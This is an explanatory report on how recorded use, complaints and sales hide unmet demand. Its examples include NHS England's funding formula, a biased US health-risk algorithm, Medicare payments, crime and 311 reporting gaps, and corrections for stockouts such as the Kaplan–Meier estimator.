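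Even when patients reach a hospital, their recorded need depends on how thoroughly staff write down their conditions. Between 2013 and 2018, the average number of diagnoses recorded per hospital stay rose from 3.83 to 5.37 in London and from 3.99 to 5.07 in the North East and Yorkshire. Part of the increase followed a new pricing system in which a patient's other illnesses affected the price of treatment more. When the analysts updated the model, estimated need rose in London and fell in the North East and Yorkshire. Of the 106 local areas, 18 lost more than 5 per cent of their weighted population, and newer data accounted for 85 per cent of those losses.

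NHS England does not believe that the health of these populations had changed. It concludes that more uniform recording produced better estimates, especially for younger people. If so, earlier budgets had depended partly on how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The analysts tried to limit the problem by using only the first 12 of the 23 secondary diagnoses that hospitals can now record, because some hospitals record many more than others.

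*Unveiling the hidden burden*, a study of undiagnosed illness in England, cites estimates that about 30 per cent of cases of high blood pressure and diabetes and 36 per cent of cases of depression go undetected. Because the ICBs share a fixed budget, missing diagnoses affect the targets only if they are more common in some areas than in others. If every area missed the same 30 per cent of its diabetes cases, each area's share would stay roughly the same.

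Anosova, Head and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the burden of underdiagnosis within England*, looked at how underdiagnosis varies. They used linked records for 1.3 million patients to find people who had died with one of 11 conditions without an earlier diagnosis. They then estimated the number of living people with the undiagnosed condition:

undiagnosed cases = deaths among undiagnosed people ÷ their annual death rate

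If 50 people a year die with an undiagnosed disease, and the disease kills one in ten undiagnosed people each year, there must be about 500 undiagnosed cases. Nobody knows the death rate for people without a diagnosis, so Anosova and colleagues assumed it equals the rate in the first year after diagnosis.

By this method, the share of cases that were undiagnosed in 2018 ranged from 16 per cent for stroke to 69 per cent for prostate cancer. Coronary heart disease and type 2 diabetes were more likely to go undiagnosed in deprived areas. The opposite was true for stroke and for depression and anxiety, and the other conditions showed no clear relationship with deprivation. Underdiagnosis could therefore move money towards some deprived areas and away from others, depending on which illnesses are common there. A general funding increase for deprived areas would not correct this well, though there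 may be other good reasons for one.

These estimates are uncertain. Anosova and colleagues expected areas with more undiagnosed disease to have more emergency admissions, but for stroke and chronic lung disease, those areas had fewer. They suggest that many people first learn of a stroke through an emergency admission, which would explain only the stroke result. The method also leaves out illness that nobody recognised even after death.

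Any feedback loop through diagnoses is slow. For 2026/27, NHS England applied the hospital model's existing weights to newer population figures, so the diagnoses still date from 2016/17 and 2017/18. If residents of an area find it harder to get into hospital today, the area's estimated need for hospital care will not fall until the next full update. Any underestimate of need based on the old records will also remain until then.

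### When a group's low use looks wrong

Some ethnic groups had lower hospital costs than White British people with otherwise similar characteristics. A purely predictive formula would have given less money to areas where these groups live. But the Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA), the independent experts who recommend the formula, found no other evidence that the groups needed less care. It interpreted their low use as unmet need and recommended changing their negative weights in the formula to zero, which treats them as having the same need as similar White British people.

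Zero is a convenient choice of weight, not an estimate of need. If people in a group cost £60 a year less than similar White British people but need care costing £100 more, the change restores £60 of a £160 shortfall. NHS England accepts that the correct weight is probably above zero in many cases, but the model does not show how far above.

A negative weight is at least easy to notice. Suppose another group needs 20 per cent more care than White British people and gets 5 per cent more. Its weight would be too low, but it would be positive and look reasonable, so nobody would correct it. The mental health part of the formula may contain cases like this. *Estimating local need for mental healthcare to inform fair resource allocation* describes how researchers built that part from the records of 43.8 million adults. It found higher costs for Irish, Black African, Black Caribbean and mixed-ethnicity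 patients than for White British patients. The higher costs may reflect greater need, but they do not show that services met all of it.

People who have had private care tend to use less NHS care afterwards, and the hospital model uses private care as one of its measures of need. But if people paid because the NHS waiting list was too long, their low NHS use reflects poor access rather than low need.

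### The adjustment for avoidable deaths

NHS England recognises that a formula based on use may miss unmet needs, so it bases part of each target on avoidable deaths, meaning deaths that public health measures or timely treatment could have prevented. For most causes, it counts only deaths before age 75. The registrar records a death whether or not the person had ever seen a doctor, so this measure does not depend on past use of care in the way that diagnoses do.

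Avoidable deaths determine 10.2 per cent of the targets for core services, 15 per cent for general practice and 5 per cent for specialised services. For core services, leaving aside differences in local costs, the calculation is

target index = 0.898 × need index + 0.102 × avoidable-deaths index

where 1 is the national average for each index. Suppose an area's past use suggests that it needs 5 per cent more per head than average, while its index for avoidable deaths is 1.5. Its target becomes 1.096 instead of 1.05, an increase of about 4 per cent.

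The deaths index rises steeply in the worst-affected places. NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) gives a weight of 1.17 per resident for a neighbourhood near the bottom of the scale and 8.58 for one near the top, so a resident of the second counts about seven times as much as a resident of the first in this part of the formula.

Much less money moves between areas than the shares suggest. When the adjustment for core services was 10 per cent, it covered about £9.1 billion but moved only about £1 billion between areas. The rest went where it would have gone anyway, because every area has some avoidable deaths and so gets some of the money.

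Unlike the weights for age or diagnoses, the 10.2, 15 and 5 per cent shares do not come from a statistical model. ACRA could not recommend a size for the adjustment based on evidence, and the 2022 review calls it "a policy decision rather than a technical judgment". General practice has the largest share because NHS England expects it to be better than hospitals at reaching people with unmet needs. Research into a separate adjustment for unmet need was due to report by 2023, but the shares for 2026/27 are unchanged.

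England adjusts for unmet need, but *How are population-based funding formulae for healthcare composed?* compared seven funding formulas and found that only four explicitly tried to do so. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales chose, as a matter of policy, to give extra weight to Indigenous and deprived populations because other evidence showed that their health was worse.

Avoidable deaths are reasonable evidence but miss a lot of illness. ACRA's working group found that they reflect physical illness moderately well and mental illness poorly. Someone with untreated arthritis or depression may live for decades in poor health, and an area with many such people would gain little from the adjustment. A high death rate can also come from smoking or bad housing, which more hospital appointments would not fix.

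The measure works against the feedback loop. If people go without care and more of them die, the area's target rises, whereas a measure based on use would lower it. The correction comes late because the 2026/27 targets use deaths from 2019 to 2023.

### Does the money reach people who went without care?

The adjustment raises an ICB's overall target, but the ICB does not have to spend the extra money on people with unmet needs. For the 2022 review, analysts held a workshop with 22 of the local commissioning groups that gained most from the adjustment and then interviewed representatives of five. Most did not know about the adjustment. They generally thought its size was plausible, but could not say how much they spent on reducing health inequalities.

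One group described its own feedback loop, in which hospital spending took up so much of its budget that little remained for services that might keep people out of hospital. The representative thought areas with the most unmet need were the most likely to be in this position. This is one account from a small and unrepresentative sample, but a better estimate of need would not solve the problem it describes. NHS England's *Allocations* web page now includes a tool that compares estimated need in different parts of an ICB, which could help local managers direct money to the right places if they use it.

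Areas also reach their targets slowly. Each ICB's budget starts from the previous year's. In 2026/27, core budgets grow by an average of 2.73 per cent, with an extra half a percentage point for ICBs more than 3 per cent below target and half a point less for those more than 3 per cent above. ICBs closer to target get smaller corrections. NHS England limits the changes so that services remain stable and ICBs can put the new money to good use.

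Under these rules, an ICB that starts 5 per cent below its target would still be about 3.5 per cent below after three years if the target did not change, and about 1.5 per cent below after ten years if the rules also stayed the same. An area can therefore remain underfunded long after the formula has accounted for its need, because it was underfunded before.

### Using cost to find the sickest patients

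A bias can have a more direct effect when an algorithm ranks individual patients than when a regional formula averages over hundreds of thousands of people. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied ranked patients by using insurance claims to predict their costs. Their 2019 study used records from 2013 to 2015, so the results describe the software of that time. The large teaching hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for extra support, and asked doctors to consider others with scores above the 55th percentile.

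Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

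Leaving race out of the algorithm made no difference to the bias, because the claims data already reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different targets, and the choice of target had a large effect. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer, working with the researchers, found the same bias in a national set of about 3.7 million patients. A version that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

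That figure comes from tests on past records and does not show what happened to patients afterwards. Counting chronic conditions is also only a partial solution. It corrects for people who were diagnosed but then got too little treatment, but it misses people who were never diagnosed, which may happen when a patient has no access to a doctor. England's hospital model has the same weakness.

In response to the study, New York State officials asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, in October 2019 to stop using it unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. A federal rule adopted in 2024 bars health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through the software they use to support decisions about care. It also gave them until May 2025 to begin looking for tools whose inputs include characteristics such as race, sex,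 age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. To detect the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, a hospital has to compare the health of patients who have the same score, because checking whether a tool uses race would not have revealed it.

### Why an accurate prediction can be the wrong payment

The 2023 *Health Affairs* paper *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* explains why predicting costs accurately can be a problem when a government or insurer decides how much to pay for each patient's care.

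Under population-based payment, a group of doctors or an insurer gets a fixed amount for each patient, however much care the patient uses. Risk adjustment raises the amount for patients who are likely to cost more. The paper argues that the purpose of risk adjustment is to support the payment system's social goals, including fairness, and not just to predict spending. If a group of patients has been getting too little care, a payment based on an accurate prediction of their spending will be inadequate too. Payments for historically disadvantaged groups therefore need to be higher than current spending on them.

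Suppose patients with a certain set of diagnoses cost $10,000 a year on average, except for a disadvantaged fifth of them, who cost $9,000. A model that doesn't use group membership as a predictor would estimate $9,800 for everybody. The payment for a disadvantaged patient is then $800 more than is usually spent on them, which could pay for extra care. If analysts add group membership to make the model more accurate, the payment falls to $9,000, which covers only the usual spending.

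The paper found this kind of overestimate in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. For Black and Hispanic patients living outside institutions, the risk-adjustment formula predicted $376 to $1,264 a year more than Medicare actually spent. After risk adjustment, these patients cost less than White patients even though their health and ability to function were worse. Moving more patients to population-based payment, with race left out of the formula, should therefore shift considerable money towards Black and Hispanic patients.

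A similar pattern of low spending can harm patients under one system and help them under another. The hospital's algorithm learned the pattern from detailed claims and ranked Black patients lower as a result. Medicare's formula relies mainly on diagnoses and basic personal characteristics, which do not fully capture the low spending, so its payments for Black patients exceed their costs.

The argument also casts doubt on a popular proposal to direct more money to disadvantaged patients by adding social factors, such as education or income, to the payment formula. The weight on a social factor depends on how that factor relates to spending after the formula has allowed for diagnoses. If less-educated patients spend less than others with the same illnesses, adding education will reduce the payments for them. The paper concludes that such additions may be counterproductive or accomplish little.

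Leaving social factors out is not enough either. The overestimates were smaller for less-educated patients, and for communities with more Black, Hispanic or less-educated residents, so these groups gain less from the existing formula. The paper therefore recommends further adjustments that deliberately depart from accurate prediction. England does this in a limited way for ethnicity, keeping ethnic group in the model but not letting low use reduce the target.

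Paying an insurer or group of doctors more than their patients currently cost does not guarantee those patients more care. The insurer or doctors could keep the difference, although the higher payment gives them a reason to attract these patients. As in England, a patient with few recorded diagnoses brings in a lower payment, whatever the reason so few were recorded.

### Medicare's benchmark adjustment

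Medicare tried a deliberate adjustment in ACO REACH, a trial payment model that started under that name in January 2023. Accountable care organisations (ACOs) are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Medicare sets a spending benchmark for each ACO, which can keep some or all of the savings if it spends less and may have to repay some or all of the excess if it spends more.

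For 2023, Medicare ranked patients by the deprivation of their neighbourhood and moved them up the ranking if they also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It raised the benchmark by $30 a month for each patient in the most disadvantaged tenth and lowered it by $6 for each patient in the less disadvantaged half. Across the whole population, the increases and reductions balance, at $300 a month each for every 100 patients.

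For an ACO with 5,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are in the most disadvantaged tenth and 1,000 are in the less disadvantaged half, the benchmark rises by $648,000 a year, or about $130 per patient. The $30 a month comes to $360 a year, slightly less than the smallest of the unintended overestimates that the Health Affairs paper found in Medicare's ordinary formula for Black and Hispanic patients.

A national ranking of neighbourhoods can also miss poor people in expensive cities, because the deprivation index includes house prices. From 2024, Medicare added a ranking within each state and considered whether patients received a low-income subsidy for prescription drugs.

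It is hard to tell whether the adjustment led to more care. Medicare's official evaluation compares the ACOs' patients with similar patients elsewhere, so it estimates the effect of the whole model. The adjustment took effect in the same year as other changes, including a requirement that every ACO write a plan to reduce health inequalities. A better test of the adjustment itself would compare ACOs that had many disadvantaged patients with ACOs that had few, before and after 2023.

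The ACO REACH trial ends on 31 December 2026. Medicare has announced a ten-year successor, LEAD, due to start in January 2027. Medicare's much larger Shared Savings Program also raises benchmarks for disadvantaged patients, through a similar adjustment introduced in 2025 for ACOs joining the program.

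## What happens when demand is measured by who reports a problem?

A problem enters the records only if somebody reports it. Areas where people report less can therefore get slower repairs or fewer patrols than their problems justify. Studies using victim surveys, repeat reports and inspections have all found large differences in reporting. These differences would widen over time only if poor service made people report less, and the evidence for that is suggestive but thin.

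Suppose one district has 100 broken streetlights and residents report 60 per cent of them, while another has 150 and residents report 40 per cent. Both districts produce 60 reports. A city that allocates repair crews by reports will send the same number to each, so the second district gets a third fewer crews per broken light.

A fairness check based on complaints would not detect this difference. The complaint-sorting software in *Scaling the Queue* has such a check, which compares the share of complaints escalated in each area. The city passes if it escalates 30 complaints from each district, even though these cover 30 per cent of the broken lights in the first district and 20 per cent in the second. *Scaling the Queue* acknowledges that the check reflects any differences in reporting unless the city corrects for them first.

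### Crimes that victims do not report

Some makers of predictive policing software have responded to criticism of feedback loops by saying that their software uses victims' reports, not arrests. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, patrols create the records directly, which they cannot do when the records come from victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether forecasts from victims' reports would still send police to the wrong places.

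Reporting rates for different parts of the same city are rarely available. Bogotá's chamber of commerce has them because it regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime that year and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

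Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining records. Each day the model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime, or about 6 per cent of the city.

In the district of Usaquén, the model predicted only 20 per cent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, it predicted 26 per cent more than the true number. The table shows the survey rates for four districts and the lowest level of true crime at which the model, on average, labelled a square a hot spot.

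| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who told the police | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | Crimes a day needed for a hot spot (simulation scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |

Usaquén had the most victims per head of any district and the lowest reporting rate. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get onto the list of hot spots. With complete records, the threshold for getting onto the list was about 0.5 in all the districts that regularly had hot spots.

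The cut-off at 50 squares made the bias worse. Usaquén's reporting rate was a little over half the average for all districts, yet the district lost four-fifths of its hot spots. A square that drops to 51st place gets no extra patrols, so a moderate undercount can remove most of a district's squares from the list.

Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts but had a low rate of crime reporting, so under-reporting did not simply follow wealth. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that the low rate may partly reflect a larger share of burglaries and thefts, which victims may see as less serious. Extra patrols for poor districts would not have corrected the error in Usaquén.

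Dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots close to correct in many districts, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes. The police would hear of 1.3 in each on average, but by chance they might hear of three in one and none in the other. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 0.13 would turn these counts into estimates of about 23 and zero.

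A real police force would have further difficulties, because the survey records where victims live rather than where the crime took place, and its reporting rates are imprecise. If the chamber of commerce spread its interviews evenly across the districts, only about 95 of the people interviewed in Usaquén were victims and about 12 of them had told the police, so the true reporting rate could easily be several percentage points away from 13 per cent.

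### Correcting for crimes nobody counted

Few cities have a survey as detailed as Bogotá's. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to infer reporting rates from census data instead. One branch of their neural network estimates the true number of crimes in a neighbourhood from past crimes and people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from local characteristics, such as poverty and unemployment. The network then multiplies the two:

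reported crimes = true crimes × reporting rate

Training adjusts the model's two branches, one estimating true crimes and the other the reporting rate, until their product matches police records. The model then predicts the next day's hot spots using only its estimate of true crimes.

Wu and Frias-Martinez tested the model on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, comparing White residents with Black, Hispanic and Asian residents on four measures of fairness. The correction reduced the gap between groups by more than 5 per cent in 69 per cent of comparisons for property crime and 85 per cent for violent crime. Accuracy usually fell. For property crime, the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed hot spots, dropped from 0.54 to 0.44 in Minneapolis but did not change in Chicago. Because the test compares forecasts with reported crimes, even a perfect correction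 could lower the score.

Police records alone cannot show whether an area has little crime or little reporting, so it is hard to check whether the model estimated reporting rates correctly. The model can separate the two only because its designers decided which characteristics affect crime and which affect reporting. If poverty affects both, the estimates could be wrong and the data would not show it.

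The direction of the change is also puzzling. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite evidence that low-income households under-report crime, so one would expect a correction to raise the estimates for poorer areas. But they say their correction reduced the share of minority residents living in predicted hot spots. That reduction may be desirable, but the correction doesn't seem to have recovered the missing reports.

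Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, are more cautious about what police records can show. Using 1.8 million records from Mexico City, they compared each of 1,058 small areas with others that had similar patterns of recorded crime, and flagged the areas that stood out. They recommend using the flags only to decide where to investigate, because an unusual record may have an innocent explanation, and finding out whether it does would take independent evidence such as a victim survey.

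### Patrols that residents may not want

In the Bogotá simulation, reporting rates differed but patrols had no effect on later records. In Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulation, patrols added to the records but every neighbourhood had the same reporting rate of 40 per cent. Neither simulation therefore shows what happens when unequal reporting and the feedback loop from patrols act together. The 40 per cent rate is an average of national rates, weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes. Semsar and colleagues accept that rates varying by neighbourhood and type of crime would be more realistic and could change the results. They also left out any effect of patrols on crime itself.

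In the Baltimore study, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used only records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. This unexpected result may also depend on the study's single reporting rate. Real victims report some kinds of crime much more often than others, so the true pattern could differ from both.

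Correcting an undercount of crime would send more officers to an area, and residents might not want them. Semsar and colleagues trace Baltimore's 2015 protests to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods, but also to slow and inadequate responses to calls for help. People can want the police to come when they call without wanting more patrols. Someone who reports a pothole, by contrast, is asking for the service that a higher forecast would bring.

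Patrols might even reduce reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that people were less likely to report a crime if police had previously initiated contact with them, and that the effect was stronger for African Americans and poorer people. If a forecast used only victims' reports, heavy patrolling could lower an area's recorded crime without making it safer.

### What repeat reports reveal

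Many North American cities take reports of non-emergency problems through 311, a phone and online service. Several people may report the same problem, such as a fallen tree, and cities can use these repeat reports to estimate reporting rates without a survey. Liu and colleagues used them to estimate how long problems had gone unreported.

The first report tells the city that the tree is down. Liu and colleagues then count any further reports until an inspector or repair crew deals with it, or until 100 days have passed. In its simplest form, the estimate is

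reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total days of observation

Suppose ten fallen trees in one neighbourhood each wait four days for an inspector after the first report, and residents report them another 20 times in total during the wait. Together the trees wait 40 days, so each is reported again once every two days on average. If people were as likely to report a tree before the first report as after it, the average tree had been down for two days before anyone told the city. In a neighbourhood with only ten repeat reports over the same total wait, the average delay would be four days. The number of fallen trees does not affect the estimate, which depends only on how often people report each tree the city knows about.

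A lower reporting rate also leaves more problems unreported. If a neighbour clears away each tree after four days, the chance that nobody has reported it by then is exp(−rate × 4), which is 14 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 37 per cent in the second.

Comparing boroughs by the number of reports per tree incident would be misleading. Manhattan had 1.12 and Queens had 1.31, but the typical wait for an inspection was about two days in Manhattan and five and a half in Queens, so people in Queens had longer to make a second report.

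### Slow reports and slow repairs in New York

Liu and colleagues analysed 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are harder to notice, the average delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens.

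Reporting rates differ partly because more people walk past a tree in a crowded area, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that residents are reluctant to report. But the links with income, education and race changed little after Liu and colleagues allowed for population density. Each link was fairly small. For example, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of White residents went with a 5.8 per cent higher reporting rate. In Chicago, where they analysed 949,352 requests, reporting was also faster in denser areas and slower in areas with more Black residents, but some other links differed.

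Slow reporting was only part of the reason for slow repairs. For the most dangerous tree problems, the typical time from incident to repair, including the reporting delay, was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so equal reporting would not have made service equal.

Tropical Storm Isaias provided a good test of the method because we know roughly when the damage occurred. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department got 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. When Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predictions correlated closely with the actual delays (0.88). For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing types of incident or neighbourhoods than at estimating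 how long a particular tree has been down.

The estimates depend on people reporting independently and at a steady rate. That assumption fails if residents stop reporting a tree after seeing that an inspector has marked it, or if one caller persuades the neighbours to call too. Liu and colleagues added a second part to the model to allow for incidents that attract only one report, and the model put about two-thirds of incidents in this category. The reporting rate is therefore estimated largely from the other third, and the delay before the first report may be different for the single-report incidents.

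The method also works poorly for problems inside people's homes, where few outsiders could make a second report, so researchers need another way to estimate how many of these problems exist. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg, 2017) compared complaints about heating and hot water in New York buildings of similar physical condition. Neighbourhoods with fewer complaints than expected had more minority residents, higher unemployment and more people with limited English. This comparison assumes that similar buildings have similar heating failures, which may not be true if some landlords are slower to repair boilers.

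### Checking reports against inspections

Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) measured the problems more directly in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*. They combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million government inspections of streets, parks, rodent infestations and other conditions. They excluded inspections prompted by complaints, since those would be concentrated in places where people complain.

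Richer, denser, older, Whiter and more educated neighbourhoods reported more problems than others in similar condition. Predictions that used both complaints and inspections were 5.3 times as strongly correlated with inspectors' ratings as predictions from complaints alone. However, only five of the 139 complaint types had inspection ratings. Predictions for the other types rely on the assumption that reporting patterns for problems such as rats or potholes also apply to problems such as noise.

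Flooding rarely stops at a neighbourhood boundary, so reports from nearby areas can also help identify unreported floods. If every surrounding area reports flooding and one does not, that area may have flooded without anyone reporting it. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used this pattern to estimate where New Yorkers had failed to report floods. Their model predicted later flood reports better than the methods they compared it with, and allocating resources with it left poorer and non-White areas less neglected. But later reports have the same bias as earlier ones, so predicting them well doesn't prove that the model found the missing floods. Better evidence comes from a test on partly artificial data, where the true reporting patterns were known and the model recovered them.

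### Does poor service put people off reporting?

Unequal reporting alone produces a constant gap in service. Suppose two districts each have 100 broken streetlights, and residents report 60 in one and 40 in the other. If crews are assigned in proportion to reports, the second district will get two-thirds as many crews as the first every year. The gap widens only if slow repairs also discourage reporting. In the earlier supply-response formula, k would be 2/3, and a supply response of 0.2 would eventually lower the ratio of the second district's crews to the first's from 0.67 to 0.60. A response of 0.5 would lower it to 0.44.

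Neglect can also increase the number of reports. When a pothole stays open for months, more people have a chance to report it. Balachandar and colleagues found more reporting where conditions were worse. New York's parks department gives priority to incidents with more reports, so a tree that waits a long time may collect more reports and move up the queue. An area's total could therefore rise even as each resident becomes less willing to report.

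A simple comparison of areas in Richmond, Virginia, cannot settle whether a feedback loop exists. Axios' *Some Richmond 311 flood complaints take years to close* (2026) describes an analysis by the University of Richmond and a local group, Southside ReLeaf, of 11,478 flood-related requests. The 9th District, which has one of the city's largest concentrations of Black and Latino residents, had the lowest call rate and was among the three districts with the longest average response times (330 to 495 days). A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but the 4th District was also among the three slowest and had one of the highest call rates. It borders the James River, so it may simply have more flooding.

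The FixMyStreet study is more informative because it followed individual users. Sjoberg and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of reporting against the chance of getting the problem fixed, and revise their estimate of that chance after their first report. A successful first report predicted a higher chance of a second report and more reports in total. However, users as well as councils can mark a problem as fixed, so enthusiastic users may be more likely both to record a success and to report again. The data also leave out people who had given up on the council before the website existed and never used it.

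BHCLI's *When Residents Report* (2025), a brief from a Harvard programme for city leaders, examines "Clean Sweeps", in which police and other city staff dealt with long-standing problems in a neighbourhood. Over the next six months, residents of the properties involved were 9 per cent more likely than those of similar properties to report service needs through 311, and 42 per cent more likely to report drug crime through the emergency number, 911. The researchers attributed this to more reporting, not more problems. In focus groups and interviews described in BHCLI's *Action Insights*, some residents who had felt neglected said the operation made the city seem worth contacting.

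This supports the idea that service affects reporting, but a Clean Sweep also involved face-to-face contact with officials, which faster repairs alone would not provide. Judging by the brief, the city also did not choose the properties at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Given the 9 per cent figure, any loop in repair requests is probably fairly weak. If a Clean Sweep amounted to doubling the service, the supply response would be about 0.12, and the ratio of crews in the streetlight example would settle at 0.63 instead of 0.67. Most of the gap would then come from the original difference in reporting. But years of neglect could have a larger effect than one good operation, and trust may be easier to lose than to rebuild. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime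 after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

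## How can hidden demand be told apart from low demand?

Analysts can't tell hidden demand from low demand using trip or sales records alone, but the difference becomes much clearer if they also know when and where supply was available. If an area sometimes had enough bikes, they can use those times to estimate the demand that went unrecorded when bikes ran out. If the area has always run out, its records give only a minimum for demand, and analysts need outside evidence, such as app searches or a period when supply rose. To show that a feedback loop caused the hidden demand, they must also show that forecasts reduced supply and that the lower supply reduced the demand recorded in the next round.

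### The smaller of two numbers

The number of trips in a day cannot be higher than the number people want or the number the vehicles can provide:

observed demand ≤ the smaller of latent demand and supply

If a station had 12 trips in a day, demand was probably low if it had 20 bikes, but could have been any number from 12 upwards if it had only 12 bikes.

*Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (Katz, 2026) applies the same rule to holiday lets, though bookings can fall short of both supply and demand because some guests never find a listing that suits them. Katz, who works at Airbnb, warns that some hosts may stop letting their homes after a city makes them register. If bookings then fall, officials who look only at bookings may conclude that fewer tourists want to come.

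Katz simulated such a change. A model trained on past bookings kept predicting about 50 per period after the new rule cut bookings to 35–40. A second model, which also tracked supply, had errors less than half as large after the change. The two models were about equally accurate before the change, so their accuracy in normal times did not show which would forecast better in a shortage. Katz designed the simulation to suit the second model and gave that model exact supply figures, which an outside researcher would rarely have.

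### Dividing by the hours in stock

The simplest correction, which clinics use for stockouts, is to calculate the rate of demand only from the time when supply was available. If a bike station records 12 trips in a 12-hour day but had bikes for only four of those hours, demand in those four hours was 3 trips an hour, not 1. A full day at that rate would have produced 36 trips.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on when the station was empty. The figure of 36 is probably too high if bikes were available from 6 to 10 in the morning and most riders are commuters, and it is too low if the bikes ran out just as the morning rush began. Analysts can reduce this error by comparing the same hour on different days. For example, they can use other weekdays at 8 a.m. to estimate demand on a Tuesday at 8 a.m. when there were no bikes. *Analytics and Bikes* describes a correction of this kind, which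 Freund, Henderson and colleagues (2019) developed with the bike-share operator Motivate. It estimates demand by time of day for both pickups and returns, because people who wanted to leave a bike at a full station are also missing from the data.

The estimate is also imprecise, as it was for the clinic that had stock on only five days. If trips arrive at random, 12 trips in four hours are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6 to 5.2 an hour, or 19 to 63 trips in a full day. Pooling several weeks of records narrows the range, provided demand has not changed over that time.

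### Using days with different stock levels

Many organisations know how much they supplied each day but not when it ran out. If the amount varied, they can estimate demand with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some leave a study before it ends. A sold-out day is similar to a patient who leaves early, because demand was at least the amount supplied but its full level is unknown.

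The table shows eight days at an invented bike station, ordered by number of trips. The operator supplied six bikes on four of the days and 12 on the other four, and each bike could make only one trip.

| Trips | Bikes supplied | What the day shows about demand | Estimated share of days with higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Exactly 4 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 5 | 12 | Exactly 5 | 7/8 × 6/7 = 75% |
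| 6 | 6 | At least 6 | 75% (no change) |
| 6 | 6 | At least 6 | 75% (no change) |
| 6 | 6 | At least 6 | 75% (no change) |
| 8 | 12 | Exactly 8 | 75% × 2/3 = 50% |
| 10 | 12 | Exactly 10 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |
| 12 | 12 | At least 12 | 25% (no change) |

All eight days had demand of at least 4, and seven had more, so the first estimate is 7/8. Each later estimate is the previous one multiplied by the share of remaining days that had even higher demand. The three days that sold out at six trips don't show whether demand went above six, so later estimates leave them out. The three remaining days certainly had demand of at least 8, and two of them had more, so the estimate falls by a third, from 75 to 50 per cent.

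In effect, the method assumes that the three sold-out days would have turned out like the days when more bikes were available. It estimates that demand exceeded 8 on half of the days, although only a quarter of the days had more than 8 recorded trips. To meet all demand on three days out of four, an operator would supply 8 bikes if it treated trips as demand, and 10 if it used the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

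The assumption fails if the operator sent 12 bikes on the days it expected to be busy. Using those days to estimate demand on an ordinary day would then give too high a figure. The method works best when supply varied for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a broken-down truck.

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* calculates how well different methods perform in the worst case, the pattern of demand that would make their stock decisions most costly. If a shop treats sales as demand, a few days with plenty of stock help at first, but their influence fades as ordinary sold-out days accumulate. The Kaplan–Meier method makes better use of the well-stocked days. In one test with 50 days of records, replacing one ordinary day with one that had enough stock to reveal all demand reduced the worst-case loss by about 23.5 per cent, and replacing five reduced it by about 61 per cent. Without any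 such days, the method stopped improving after a few tens of observations.

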